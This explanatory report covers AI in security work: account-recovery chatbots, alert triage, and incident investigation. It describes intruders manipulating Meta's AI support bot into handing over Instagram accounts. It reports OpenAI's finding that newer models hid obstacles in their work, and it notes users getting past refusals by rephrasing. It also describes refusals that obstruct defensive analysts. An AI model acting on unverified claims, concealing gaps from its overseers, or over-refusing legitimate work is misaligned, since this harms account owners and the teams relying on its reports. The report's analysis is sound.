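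Little evidence shows how people fare after following a chatbot's advice. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, found no study of how AI models affect the security habits of people who don't write software. A study by Duesterwald and colleagues comes close, but it measured whether people acted and did not check whether they were safer afterwards. Kayser-Bril also asked three German computer repair shops whether they had seen customers harmed by a chatbot's instructions. Two had not, but the third, in Munich, had seen several people run tests on a failing hard drive and restart it repeatedly, which can make the damage worse. Alexey Lavrov, who works on devices there, thinks that chatbots go along with a customer's wish to fix the problem alone, even when that is impossible. People with a hijacked account may make the same mistake, because only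 the provider can decide to give the account back.

### An assistant with the power to reset accounts

That decision depends on proof of identity, and some providers now let an AI system handle part of the process. In 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant to help with account recovery and other requests. It could change people's accounts, whereas Meta's earlier chatbot, which had told Dave Gaudreau that a fraudster's phone number was genuine, could only give him bad information.

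Intruders found they could talk Meta's AI support bot into handing over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), they took over the dormant Obama White House account and the accounts of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, and briefly posted pro-Iranian images on them. They also hit the account of Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. Meta issued an emergency fix around the start of June and said it was securing the affected accounts, but didn't disclose how many there were.

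The assistant apparently had permission to change account details but no reliable way to check that the person asking owned the account. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. Malwarebytes, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that the attack failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, even when the second factor was only a code sent by text message. The intruders couldn't get past that check by talking to the chatbot.

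In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, security expert Schneier (2026) thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but argues that nobody can block the whole class of such tactics and concludes that AI chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. This conclusion is persuasive when the chatbot decides who owns the account, but less so when ordinary software decides and the chatbot only explains the decision. For example, a commenter on Schneier's post proposed sending password resets only to addresses the owner had securely set up beforehand, whatever anyone told the chatbot.

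The rule would probably have stopped these takeovers, but it is hard to apply to somebody whose recovery details an intruder has already replaced. If the software sends reset codes to the contact details now on file, the thief will receive the code that the man from the opening example requests. The software would need to keep his old number on record, treat last night's change as suspect, and perhaps delay resets for both of them while it sends a warning to the earlier contact details. The delay would frustrate him, but it would also let him object if the thief requested the next reset.

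## Sorting the alert queue in a security team

Security software raises an alert whenever an event, such as an accountant signing in at 02:14, matches one of its rules. The alert waits in a queue until an analyst closes it or escalates it for a fuller investigation. An analyst can have several hundred alerts to get through, and many teams have another queue for suspicious emails that employees report. An analyst may not have time to check everything carefully, but hurrying increases the risk of closing an alert about a real attack.

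### Why most alerts are harmless

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. The SOC has nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning the rule correctly matched an event that had an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that an organisation knowingly keeps to run an old program. The accountant's sign-in would be a benign trigger if it came through a privacy service.

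Benign triggers are hard for an AI to sort because the alert is correct about what happened, and the innocent explanation may not be in any log.

With a base rate of 0.01%, an AI that caught every successful attack and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other alerts would still be wrong in about 99 of every 100 flags. The supercomputing centre has an unusually open network, so other organisations may have a different mix of alerts. Better sorting can't reveal an attack that raises no useful alert, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the centre's 11 successful attacks in those years.

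### Reordering, explaining and closing

An AI can move the alerts most likely to be attacks to the front of the queue, explain an alert to the analyst who opens it, or close alerts that nobody has looked at. Closing alerts is the most obviously risky of these. Reordering them is also risky, even though every alert stays in the queue, because analysts who only have time for a quarter of it will never see an attack that the AI puts near the bottom.

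*CT0* (2026) reports a test in which using a model to reorder alerts did much worse than chance. The researchers grouped 1.6 million alerts by machine, type and five-minute period, and had their own security model choose about a quarter of the groups for review. Its choices included only 6.0% of the groups linked to an attack, whereas a random choice would have included about 25%. An ordinary Qwen model did no better, at 5.7%. Putting the most frequent alerts first captured 42.4%, perhaps because scanning a network sets off the same rule repeatedly. The models were given only the type of alert and a rough count, which evidently wasn't enough to rank the groups well.

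General-purpose models have also been poor at judging urgency. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 178 alerts from a simulated company network, presented one at a time. GPT-4o rated 78 alerts, nearly half, as high or critical priority. Only 21 of those deserved it, and the model gave a lower rating to 9 alerts that were urgent.

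### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how an AI's sorting and verdicts affect analysts. Bono works for Microsoft and tested one of the company's security agents, not a general-purpose assistant. The agent sorts emails that employees report as suspicious.

Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups:

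- The control group (52 analysts) reviewed emails in random order without any AI.
- The aware group (56 analysts) received the emails that the agent judged malicious first, and could see its verdicts and explanations.
- The blind group (59 analysts) received emails in the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them and saw no verdicts.

Each analyst judged whether each of 25 emails was malicious, using screenshots, the full message source, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 (about 12%) were malicious, a far higher base rate than in the supercomputing centre's alerts.

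The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. Each queue had one malicious email marked "harmless" and one harmless email marked "malicious", with a plausible explanation for each verdict. The agent's other 23 verdicts were correct, so its precision and recall were both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "harmless" verdicts about 95% of the time. Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

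The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This is a calculated figure, because the aware analysts reviewed all 25 emails, whereas the real product closes those it judges harmless. Bono worked out what would have happened if the analysts had seen only the flagged emails. The calculation amounts to multiplying three ratios:

gain = (*q* / *b*) × (*a* / *c*) × (*t* / *s*)

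Here *q* is the agent's precision and *b* is the base rate. Analysts recognise a fraction *a* of malicious emails with the agent and *c* without it. They spend an average of *t* minutes on each email without the agent, and *s* minutes on each flagged email with it.

If the agent's precision is 100% and the base rate is 11.8%, the first ratio alone is about 8.5, because analysts no longer open any harmless emails. They spend longer on each email they open, which helps bring the overall gain down to 6.5. By comparing the aware and blind groups, Bono attributed 83% of the gain to prioritising the queue and leaving out emails judged harmless, and the other 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

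The 6.5 figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. At the more realistic precision of 80%, the gain falls to 5.0, and if 20% of the emails are also malicious, it falls to 3.1. The formula leaves out the agent's recall, so wrongly closing malicious emails doesn't reduce the gain, and an agent that flagged one obvious fraud and closed everything else would score very well.

Recall, the share of malicious emails caught, needs a separate check. Analysts without the agent caught 79% of malicious emails. With an agent that was 80% accurate and closed the emails it judged harmless, the figure would have been 70%. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap was only 4 percentage points and could easily have been chance. The trial doesn't settle whether the agent made analysts miss more malicious emails.

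The planted errors had very different effects depending on their direction.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong answers, aware group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly marked malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, falsely marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, falsely marked malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | 14% | 35% |

Aware analysts were not significantly more likely than the control group to misjudge emails that the agent had wrongly called "malicious", and Bono concludes that they were not simply rubber-stamping those verdicts. However, each analyst saw only one such email, and the results are compatible with anything from an improvement of 13 percentage points to a worsening of 25. The false "harmless" verdicts clearly misled people, who missed 46% of those emails with the agent and 17% without it.

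The aware group also spent about 50% longer than the control group on each malicious email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. The table also lists 56.9 as the control group's time per email for the "full corpus", but this must be the time for the whole queue, because five malicious emails at 1.9 each and 20 harmless ones at 2.4 each come to 57.5. Analysts therefore spent roughly two minutes on each email and just under an hour in total.

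In an earlier trial that Microsoft ran of its Security Copilot assistant, 149 novices worked 26% faster. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes that trial as an unblinded vendor evaluation. Microsoft also ran the newer trial, but that trial is more informative because it had a blind group.

### Should the agent close emails unseen?

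Bono argues that analysts should not review emails the agent judges harmless. Analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway, so the review takes time and adds little protection.

We can test this argument by applying the trial's figures to 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious. With 80% precision and recall, the agent flags 118 emails, 94 of them malicious. It closes the other 882, including 24 malicious ones. The table shows estimated results for four ways of working, using the error rates above and assuming the times are in minutes.

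| What people review | Malicious emails found | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without AI | 97 | 312 | 39 |
| Only the 118 flagged emails | 83 | 13 | 5 |
| The flagged emails, then the other 882 with the agent's verdict showing | 96 | 133 | 32 |
| The flagged emails, then the other 882 with the verdict hidden | 103 | 313 | 40 |

(The first row would be 93 malicious emails if based on the control group's overall recall of 79%, which doesn't quite match the rates for each type of email.)

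Judged only on time, Bono's argument is strong. Among the flagged emails, analysts find a malicious one about every four minutes. If they go on to review the other 882 with the verdicts showing, they recover about 13 of the 24 that the agent missed, spending roughly two hours for each one recovered. They also wrongly flag about 120 more harmless emails, and acting on those mistakes could delete genuine messages or block real customers.

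The claim that a second look gives little protection is weaker, because it depends on analysts seeing the verdict. The control group caught 83% of the same kind of email, and at that rate analysts would recover about 20 of the 24. A team could get closer to that result by hiding the verdicts, but it would then spend about 35 hours on the 882 emails and wrongly flag about 300 harmless ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed email could do. At least one employee was suspicious enough to report it, but colleagues may have received the same message. If the security team replies that the email is harmless, the employee who reported it may open the link after all. Nearly two hours is a lot of work to catch a crude gift-card scam, but not to catch a fake invoice sent to the person who approves large payments. A team could therefore let the agent close some types of email and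 have people review others.

The estimates of 13 and 20 recovered emails are probably too high. Bono created the false "harmless" verdicts from malicious emails that the agent had caught. The ones it misses in real use are likely to be subtler, so people would probably miss more of them too. The estimates also rest on only 11 real malicious emails, which can't represent the full variety a company receives.

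### Checking what the system closes

A team that closes alerts without looking at them needs a way to find its mistakes. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how the security company Sophos does this for the customers whose networks it monitors. The company's system uses conventional machine learning rather than a language model. It predicts whether analysts would investigate an alert, based on how they handled similar ones in the past.

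Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, covering every category. From this sample, it estimated a miss rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two of the misses, the same incident had raised another alert that the system kept open. Both exceptions arose because the system followed wrong labels that analysts had given to earlier alerts.

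These results are better evidence for closing alerts than a short laboratory test, but they measure agreement with Sophos's analysts, so a threat the analysts would also have dismissed doesn't count as a miss. The low miss rate may not apply to reported emails, because a break-in often sets off several alerts, while a phishing email may give the team only one chance to catch the attack.

The same sampling would still be useful for the 882 closed emails. Reviewing 5% of them with the verdicts hidden would take less than two hours and uncover about one malicious email. That would do little to protect anybody directly, but after several months the team could roughly estimate the agent's real recall.

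### What the AI looks at before deciding

The Microsoft agent judged complete emails, while an alert often describes a single event. The models that Rieger and colleagues tested saw only the alert, as ChatGPT would if an analyst pasted one in. GPT-4o caught 98 of the 104 real threats but also flagged 52 of the 74 false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged only 22 false alarms but missed 31 real threats. A simple classifier trained on labelled alerts from the same simulated network scored best overall.

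A model can do much better if it also receives the surrounding logs and instructions for investigating them. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested this at the University of Oslo in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of web server logs from a public test dataset, taken either from an attack in which somebody tried many passwords or from a quiet period.

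In the simple version of the test, the model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, including the number of events and the most common types of alert. It then gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. In the full version, the model followed a fixed procedure:

1. It chose up to four ready-made database queries, such as one listing the addresses that had set off the most alerts. It could also write a query of its own, and had to choose keywords to look for in the text logs.
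2. Ordinary software checked the queries and ran them.
3. The model summarised what the searches had found.
4. It gave a verdict based on that summary, or asked for one more round of searches.

The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs.

| Model | Attack called malicious, overview only | Attack called malicious, full procedure | Quiet period called benign, overview only | Quiet period called benign, full procedure |
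|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |

No model identified the attack from the overview. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku nearly always answered "uncertain", which was reasonable given how little they had seen, while Gemma called everything benign. With the full procedure, the models identified the attack in about 93% of runs. GPT-5-mini would have been good at spotting this attack, but it still answered "uncertain" for the quiet period every time, so it wouldn't have removed any harmless alerts from the queue.

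The improvement was partly due to better evidence, because the procedure let the models search text logs that the overview didn't cover. Those logs recorded 286 failed logins for one user. The study therefore can't show how much the procedure would help a model that already had the same evidence. The instructions also mentioned repeated login failures as something to look for, which suited this attack. Running a model 100 times on the same logs shows that it is consistent, but not that it would recognise a different attack.

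Newer models have done well when given the right evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 correctly. On a second set, Claude was right about 31 of 35. For each alert, the models received a recording of the relevant network traffic, so they didn't have to find it among an organisation's logs.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had GPT-4.1 look for the evidence itself. They replayed four days of logs from a simulated organisation and gave the model one alert at a time, with tools for searching the logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks. They compared five common ways of organising the work, from a verdict after at most three searches to methods that had the model check its own answer.

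Every method wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70%. The quick verdict did best. Self-checking often made the results worse. In one method, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. Using ReAct, a method in which the model uses each result to choose its next step, GPT-4.1 closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result is good evidence that no records exist only if the search would have found them. In the accountant's case, an assistant might search for other foreign sign-ins under a misspelt username, find none and treat that as reassuring.

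Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, an agent with stricter rules. It can close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. One part proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third makes the final decision. Using the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA wrongly closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

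The test was easier than it appears from these figures, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That is encouraging, but 20 alerts is a small sample, and both scenarios came from the same family of simulated networks.

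### Timing the work on real tickets

Tests on recorded data can't show how much time an AI would save in a working security operations centre (SOC). *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, measured this on eight real tickets, the records analysts use to track alerts. Two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an agent on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that organisations can run on their own computers. The agent could search the SOC's logs, look up suspicious addresses and write a report for an analyst to check.

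The researchers handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report that the agent reduced the time by about 40%, but their table gives a total reduction of 36%, from 105 minutes to 68. The order made a large difference:

| Order | Total time by hand | Total time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
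| With the agent first (4 tickets) | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |

Researchers already knew something about the ticket when they tried the second method, so it is fairer to compare only the first attempts. These took an average of about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent. That suggests a saving of 37%, but the two groups contained different tickets, and only four each. The researchers had also built the agent, so analysts who are new to it might save less time.

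One ticket in the paper shows what can go wrong if nobody checks the agent's report. The alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a request to a website. It said the commands might be disguised with a function called "REVERSE". The agent relied on the alert and the bad reputation of the sender's address, called the request malicious, and recommended disconnecting the web server. An analyst then told it to examine the traffic. The request was for an ordinary picture with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

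## Investigating and writing up an incident

The SOC analyst phones the accountant, who has been at home all night and doesn't use a privacy service. The foreign sign-in at 02:14 was therefore an intruder's, and the analyst now has to work out what the intruder did. In the rest of this invented incident, the analyst decodes a command, searches the logs, builds a timeline, looks for the cause, helps to remove the intruder and writes a summary. Each stage relies on the one before, so an early mistake can end up in the final report, where readers can't spot it.

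### Decoding a command

At 02:31, the intruder used the accountant's account to reach a file server and ran a command in PowerShell, a tool for controlling Windows computers with typed instructions. Most of the command is a long string in Base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. Legitimate programs use Base64 too, but it also hides what a command does from anyone skimming the log. The analyst pastes the command into an assistant, which explains that the command downloads a program from a web address and runs it without showing a window.

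Ordinary software can decode Base64 exactly, without a key, but a language model without such software may get a character wrong. If the error is in the web address, the analyst will search the logs for an address that no computer ever contacted, find nothing and conclude that the program reached only one machine. It is safer to decode the string with software and ask the model only to explain the result.

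Analysts seem to ask for this kind of explanation more than anything else. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. Roughly 31% were about commands, 22% were requests for help with writing or editing text, and 11% were about code and scripts. Judging by the published counts, more than nine in ten exchanges ended within three questions. Use grew from fewer than 10 questions a day to more than 30, but one analyst sent about 600 questions and 34 of the 45 used the tool only lightly.

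Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers conclude that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decisions themselves. Analysts did make the decisions, because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems and couldn't close or escalate anything, but it's less clear that they preferred this. Company rules barred them from pasting confidential data, so they often couldn't have given GPT-4 enough evidence for a verdict. When they asked what a command did, the answer often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so they could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

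The Australian science agency CSIRO, which analysed the data, described most of these tasks as routine and low-risk (CSIRO, 2025). That is fair for polishing an email, but explaining a command is low-risk only if the explanation is right. The study didn't measure how often the explanations were right or whether the analysts worked faster. One analyst gave up on the tool after two wrong answers in a row.

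Practitioners elsewhere report similar habits and problems. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about AI in security operations from three Reddit forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response came up most often, in 43% of the posts that mentioned a use. But it accounted for only 18% of the posts describing uses that people had adopted, behind scripts and queries (28%) and reports (26%), which are easier to check. Of 58 opinions on reliability, 55 were negative. One person made up a malware name, and the model described the malware anyway. The posters were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't verify that they worked in security.

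### When the assistant refuses

An analyst asking how a malicious script works may send much the same text as a criminal trying to improve it. Developers train models to refuse some of these requests because the skills that help analysts also help attackers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

There is little evidence on how often refusals interfere with defensive work. At eSentire, one analyst stopped using GPT-4 immediately after it refused a request. Refusals were probably uncommon there. Singh and colleagues discarded only 32 of 3,122 questions because GPT-4 had given no meaningful answer, and some of those lacked the necessary input. But most of the questions were about explaining commands or editing text, which a filter is unlikely to block. An assistant is more likely to refuse to help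 someone reproduce an attack to see what traces it leaves.

Newer models may also apply different limits to different users. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers the model's safety testing, OpenAI says it trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, refusing a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. This could spare most people unnecessary refusals, but an automated system might flag a SOC analyst as high risk for pasting in malware every day.

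Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. The developer checks in advance who a customer is and what work they do, then relaxes some restrictions for approved defenders. This helps because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether someone is defending a network or attacking it. But it benefits only defenders who applied before the incident, which a small company is unlikely to have done. Anyone who steals an approved account also gains its privileges, so the developer still has to monitor approved accounts.

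Refusals may hinder an honest analyst more than a patient attacker. Some of the Reddit posters got round a model's restrictions by rephrasing the question, but an analyst in a hurry may not have time for that, and rephrasing would be a poor basis for an incident plan. A team can find out beforehand which kinds of request its assistant refuses and keep an alternative ready, such as a model that runs on its own computers.

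### Searching the logs

The decoded command gives the analyst a web address, a program name and a time to search for. The analyst needs to know which other computers contacted that address and what else the intruder did with the account. This information is in databases with their own query languages, so the analyst describes the search in plain English, the assistant writes a query, and the database returns matching records.

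A query that runs but searches the wrong data is more dangerous than one that produces an error message, because the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the alert shows British Summer Time and the log uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind. Searching the log for events between 02:00 and 03:00 will cover the wrong hour and may return nothing. As in the alert tests, an assistant may mistake the empty result for a sign that nothing is wrong. The analyst can test the query by checking that it finds a known event, such as the 02:14 sign-in.

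*Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) describes how much trouble analysts have writing queries in a working SOC. Two graduate students spent six months inside a company's security team, first observing and then handling alerts themselves. The main log system had its own query language, and the documentation didn't cover many of the searches they needed. When they couldn't write a suitable query in a reasonable time, they had to ask the affected employee what had happened and wait for a reply. The supplier offered an AI query writer, but it wasn't allowed to access some of the company's data.

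The students and analysts therefore built a companion tool together. When an analyst asks for a query, the tool finds notes on how the team handles similar investigations, including queries that have worked, and gives them to the language model along with the request. Somebody had to write those notes first, and much of the knowledge existed only in the analysts' heads. The analysts were willing to help but kept putting it off until the head of the SOC required it.

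A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the team still used the tools. One analyst had said earlier that better queries gave them more data and reduced the need to contact employees. The team's continued use is encouraging, because security teams often abandon tools that outsiders design for them. But the analysts had helped to build this one, and the researchers didn't measure how often its queries were correct.

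### Building the timeline

The analyst gives the assistant the records from each search and asks it to put them in order. In the invented incident, a careful timeline would look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | The accountant's phone checks for email from home | Sign-in log |
| 02:14 | Somebody signs in to the account from abroad | Sign-in log |
| 02:31 | The account opens a session on the file server and runs the encoded command | Server log |
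| 02:33 | The server downloads a program | Firewall log |
| 02:40–03:25 | No records | Server log |
| 03:41 | The server sends two gigabytes of data to an outside address | Firewall log |

Real logs are far too long to paste into an assistant whole. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Windows computer produced nearly 1.8 million log lines in three minutes. The researchers condensed these to 3,189 lines, each showing one program acting on something else, such as a file or a network address. They then split the condensed logs into pieces of 400 lines, which the model examined separately. A model working this way can't connect an event in one piece with its consequence in another.

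The test, called AuditBench, covers 51 scenarios. Some come from attacks and ordinary activity that the researchers staged on their own machines, and others from a large public dataset. The models judged whether an attack had taken place and looked for three things that matter to a timeline: the intruder moving to another machine, leaving a way to get back in, and stealing data. The table combines both sets of condensed logs, with the number of false findings in brackets.

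| Model | Moves to another machine | Ways back in | Data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 24 (3) | 5 of 9 (3) | 7 of 7 (3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 24 (12) | 7 of 9 (8) | 5 of 7 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 24 (45) | 8 of 9 (42) | 7 of 7 (37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 of 24 (41) | 7 of 9 (25) | 7 of 7 (18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 24 (19) | 4 of 9 (18) | 3 of 7 (5) |

GPT-5 found every theft with few false findings, but missed 22 of the 24 moves to another machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more of the moves, but about four in five of those it reported were false. The published false-positive rates look tiny, at 0.1% or less, because the researchers divided the number of false findings by tens of thousands of log lines. The number itself matters more to an analyst, who has to check every finding.

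When the models did recognise an attack, their explanations were usually accurate. Many of the false findings seem to have come from unusual names or bursts of activity, both of which are common on healthy computers. An analyst who asks for a timeline could therefore get one that lists a software update as part of the attack.

These models are no longer current, and progress has been fast. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than models from the previous 18 months, especially on complex investigations. The researchers also tested the models on tasks published after their training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

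*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max in September 2026. Each model received the logs of an attack without an alert or any other clue, and had to draw a diagram showing who did what, in what order, and what caused what. Another AI model compared the diagram with a reference version and gave it several scores between 0 and 1.

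The researchers ran the models in various agent systems, which divide up the work and manage the models' tools differently. The system they designed themselves scored best, with 0.89 for identifying individual actions but only 0.65 for order and cause, and 0.61 for details such as the files and accounts involved. In a simpler system with a single agent, scores for order and cause ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. So a timeline from these models could contain mostly the right events but get their order or causes wrong. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

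### How closely the tests resemble live work

Investigators often have to trace an intruder over days or weeks. In AuditBench, most of the logs from the public dataset cover a minute or less, and many cover 20 seconds. Anand and colleagues chose those short periods because they already knew when the attacks had happened. A real analyst has an alert to start from but may not know whether the break-in began that night or months earlier. The researchers also left out some attacks with evidence spread over very long periods because running the models on so much data would have cost too much.

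*CyberClear* gives the models more to read, with hundreds of thousands of characters of logs in an average case, but 318 of its 450 cases contain only one attack step and so don't test whether a model can put steps in the right order. Depending on the model, the best system averaged 0.84 to 0.87 across all five scores on single-stage attacks and 0.69 to 0.73 on attacks with several stages. The range for attacks with several stages is a better guide to the accountant's case.

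The scores also depend on other AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 drew the reference diagrams, GPT-4o and human experts checked them, and GLM-5.2 compared them with the answers. A model may have lost points for a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference. A score of 0.65 also doesn't mean that the model got 65% of the attack right.

*OrgForge-IT (2026)* criticises other tests for turning SOC work into multiple-choice questions. The options can give away what to look for, which is help an analyst doesn't get in a real investigation. The paper's own test has models search 51 days of simulated activity, seven days at a time, for signs of an employee misusing access. That is closer to the length of a real investigation, though the simulated records may be much tidier than a real company's logs.

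In live work, unlike in these tests, the analyst can ask a colleague whether an odd program belongs on the server, request another log, or phone the accountant again. A model that did badly with a fixed set of logs might do better if it produced the right questions and somebody answered them.

### Gaps the assistant doesn't mention

The invented timeline has no server records from 02:40 to 03:25. The intruder may have been inactive or may have switched off logging, or the assistant may have failed to open a log file. If the assistant reports the gap, the analyst can look for another source. If it leaves the gap out, the timeline goes straight from the download at 02:33 to the transfer at 03:41 and reads as if nothing happened in between.

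In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed a weakness of this kind. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

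OpenAI's finding shows that a newer model can be worse at reporting what it couldn't do, even if it is better at the task, but we can't infer from it how often these models would hide a gap in security logs. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Similar instructions might help in a SOC, but the team would have to test them by deliberately removing a log file and checking whether the assistant mentions it.

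If the gap went unreported, nobody would ask which files the intruder opened during those 45 minutes, or whether the intruder used the server to reach other machines. The company might then tell its customers that it had no evidence of access to their records, which would be true only because nobody had looked for it.

Software can find many such gaps without AI. For each log, it can list the first and last records, the number of records and any unusually long gap between them. The analyst can compare this list with the assistant's timeline. A server that is quiet at night may have innocent gaps in its log, so the analyst should also compare one log with another. In this case, the firewall log shows the server sending data at 03:41, so a long gap in the server's log before then is suspicious.

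A dashboard label doesn't prove that a monitoring program is running. At the company Hahn and colleagues studied, the program on a computer counted as active if it had reported in the past four hours, so one that had been stopped for 45 minutes would still have appeared healthy. The students also found that the data they retrieved lacked the status labels described in the supplier's documentation, so they had to work out the labels themselves.

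### Finding the cause

The analyst next gives the assistant the timeline and asks how the intruder got in. The sign-in at 02:14 shows only that the intruder already had a way into the account. The accountant may have typed the password into a fake login page last week, malware on the accountant's laptop may have stolen it, or the intruder may have found it in data leaked from another company. The assistant may suggest phishing because it is common, so the analyst needs to look for the phishing email before accepting that explanation. The wrong explanation leads to the wrong fix, because a new password won't help while malware is still on the laptop.

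Models can also mistake the order of events for cause and effect. In one *CyberClear* case, a Python program started Bash, a program that runs typed commands on Linux. Bash then ran two separate commands: stty, which changes how the command window behaves, and chmod, which made a script called linpeas.sh ready to run. An agent system using GPT-5.6-Terra produced a diagram in which Python started stty directly, and stty led to chmod and the script. The log recorded which program had started which, so an analyst could have corrected the diagram by looking up a few entries.

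Chen and colleagues designed a system to catch such errors by repeating the suspected attack steps on isolated computers. If a step doesn't work, or doesn't fit the logs, the system revises its explanation. This can rule out an impossible sequence of events, but a step that works in this test may not have happened on the company's server.

The companion tool that Hahn and colleagues built could also analyse an incident's alerts and logs and produce a summary of the likely cause, contributing factors, the systems affected, and ways to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Analysts found later versions more relevant and thought the tool would save time. But the company rarely wrote formal reports on causes, so the researchers had few past cases with known causes to test it on.

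### Containing the intruder

Once it has a timeline and a likely cause, the assistant can draft a list of actions. In this case, it might suggest disabling the account, ending its open sessions, disconnecting the file server, blocking the web address and removing the downloaded program. The order matters because switching off the server erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. The team may want to save a copy of the memory first, but waiting gives the intruder more time, so somebody has to decide which risk is worse.

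The list can only cover what the investigation found. In AuditBench, GPT-5 missed four of the nine ways back in that attackers had left on the machines. A team using a list based on those results could remove the program and reset the password, then find the intruder back on the server the next night. False findings also cause damage. An agent described earlier recommended disconnecting a web server because of an ordinary picture's filename, which would have taken the website offline for no reason.

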